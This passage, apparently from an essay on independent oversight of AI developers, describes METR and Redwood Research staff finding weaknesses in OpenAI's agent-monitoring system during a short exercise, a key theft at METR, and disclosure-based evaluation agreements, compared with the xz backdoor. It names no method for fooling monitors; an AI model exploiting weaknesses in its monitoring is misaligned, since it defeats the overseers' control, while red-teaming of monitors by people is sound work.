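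But outsiders can find faults in a short time. METR lists among its work a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Three weeks is far too short, though, to establish that no other weaknesses existed.

Giving outsiders deep access also gives thieves more ways in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

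The agreements of autumn 2026 mostly rely on disclosure instead of independent approval. The developer still sets many of the limits, but the evaluator may tell the public about them. This takes much less work than reviewing every request, and it gives a developer some reason not to ask for limits that would look bad. Disclosure works only if somebody reads it and knows enough to object. Jia Tan's request to turn off ifunc was public from the day it was made, and nobody is known to have questioned it before Freund found the backdoor.
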